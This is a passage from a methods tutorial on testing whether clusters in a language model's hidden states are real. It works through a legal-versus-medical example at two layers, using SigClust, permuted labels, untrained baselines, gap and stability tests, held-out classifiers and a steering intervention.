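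A pass still doesn't prove that there are two groups, because a single cloud can also be non-Gaussian if it is curved or has many extreme points. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) therefore describes SigClust as unsuitable for data that are far from Gaussian, and instead compares the data with a more flexible distribution that has a single peak.

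Small groups cause the opposite problem. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows a case where the standard test fails to confirm a split between a few outliers and the rest. If the second group at layer 8 had only 40 of the 2,000 states, the same distance between centres would account for less than 2% of the variance, and 2-means would probably split the data elsewhere. For more than two groups, *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) applies the Gaussian comparison to the splits in a tree of clusters.

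The variances are hard to estimate from a small sample. With 50 points in 1,000 dimensions, the largest sample variances are much too high, and the original SigClust could report too many false clusters when one direction dominated. A sample of 2,000 states is much safer, but a few first-token states with very large norms can still create a dominant direction.

**Permuted labels.** The researcher shuffles the "legal" and "medical" labels among the sentences. This tests whether the topics are related to the positions of the states, but not whether the states form clusters, because the states don't change. If the sentences come from a few long documents, the researcher should shuffle the labels between whole documents, because sentences from one document resemble each other for many reasons besides their topic.

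Legal and medical sentences contain different words, so even an untrained network's hidden states may differ by topic. To check this, the researcher runs the same sentences through ten networks with random weights. At layer 8, an average of 55% of a state's 15 nearest neighbours share its topic, compared with 98% in the trained model. At layer 2, the figures are 61% for the untrained networks and 62% for the trained model, so training has added almost nothing to the pattern there.

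### Step 6: Test the claim without a map

The last tests use all 768 numbers in each state. To test the gap, the researcher runs 2-means on half of the states, then projects the other half onto the line through the two centres. Using the same states for both steps would exaggerate the gap, because in 768 dimensions some direction almost always separates a given set of points by chance.

| Test | Layer 8 | Layer 2 | For comparison |
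|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with the same topic (of 15) | 98% | 62% | 50%, permuted labels |
| Silhouette by topic | 0.16 | 0.06 | Within 0.001 of zero, permuted labels |
| States in the middle third between the centres | 2% | 20% | 21%, Gaussian |
| States grouped the same way by two random halves | 99.9% | 98% | 96% to 99%, Gaussian |
| Classifier on 400 new sentences | 99% | 74% | 50%, guessing |
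| Classifier on new sentences of matched length | 98% | 53% | 50%, guessing |

Neighbour purity, in the first row, is the most direct test of the claim about neighbours. It clearly supports the claim at layer 8. At layer 2, the purity of 62% is above chance but far too low for the groups to be separate.

Both layers pass the silhouette test, with a score higher than any of 999 permutations, but passing does not mean that the topics are well separated. The labels at layer 2 carry enough information to score higher than permuted labels, yet a score of 0.06 means that the topics overlap almost completely. The score at layer 8 is not high either. Pairs from different topics are on average 15.4 units apart and pairs from the same topic 12.8, a difference of 20%. The groups are real, but UMAP makes them look much farther apart than they are.

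Labels taken from the map make the problem worse. If the researcher cut the layer 2 cloud in two and used the halves as labels, the silhouette score would rise to about 0.12, which would look impressive next to the score for permuted labels. But a Gaussian cut in the same way also scores 0.12. When the labels come from the data, the researcher must cut the null data in the same way.

The third row gives the results of the test for a gap. At layer 8 the middle is nearly empty, which also addresses the concern that a curved or long-tailed cloud might have produced the SigClust result. At layer 2 the middle is about as full as it would be in a Gaussian.

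Cluster stability, in the fourth row, is weak evidence on its own. The researcher runs 2-means on two random halves, uses each result to assign all 2,000 states to groups, and counts how many states get the same group both times. At layer 2, 98% do. However, 2-means cuts any long cloud across the middle, in nearly the same place each time, so agreement can be high even without separate clusters. Low stability would still count against the clusters, but high stability supports them only if it exceeds the stability of the null.

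A linear classifier has to be tested on new data. In 768 dimensions it can perfectly fit about half of all possible labellings of 1,538 points, so high accuracy on the training sentences is very weak evidence of a real pattern. The new sentences should differ from the old ones in ways that don't matter to the claim, such as their publisher, and the topics should be matched on anything else that might explain the result, such as sentence length. At layer 2, matching the legal and medical sentences by length reduces accuracy from 74% to 53%, which is within the 45% to 55% range that guessing on 400 sentences gives about 95% of the time, so the clumps at that layer mostly reflected sentence length.

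A classifier can also succeed when there is no gap between the topics, as long as their activations differ. Its accuracy is therefore evidence that the topics differ, while the nearly empty middle is evidence that they form separate groups.

To show that the model uses the difference, the researcher also has to change the hidden states and measure how the output changes, as Engels and colleagues did with the days of the week. At layer 8, the researcher takes the average medical state minus the average legal one and adds it to the states of new legal sentences. The probability that the next word comes from a fixed list of medical terms rises from 3% to 17%. Adding random vectors of the same length leaves the probability between 3% and 4%, so the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. At layer 2, the same procedure raises the probability only to 4%.

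If the probability at layer 8 had stayed at 3%, the two groups would still exist, and the researcher would have had to drop only the claim that the model uses this direction to choose its words.
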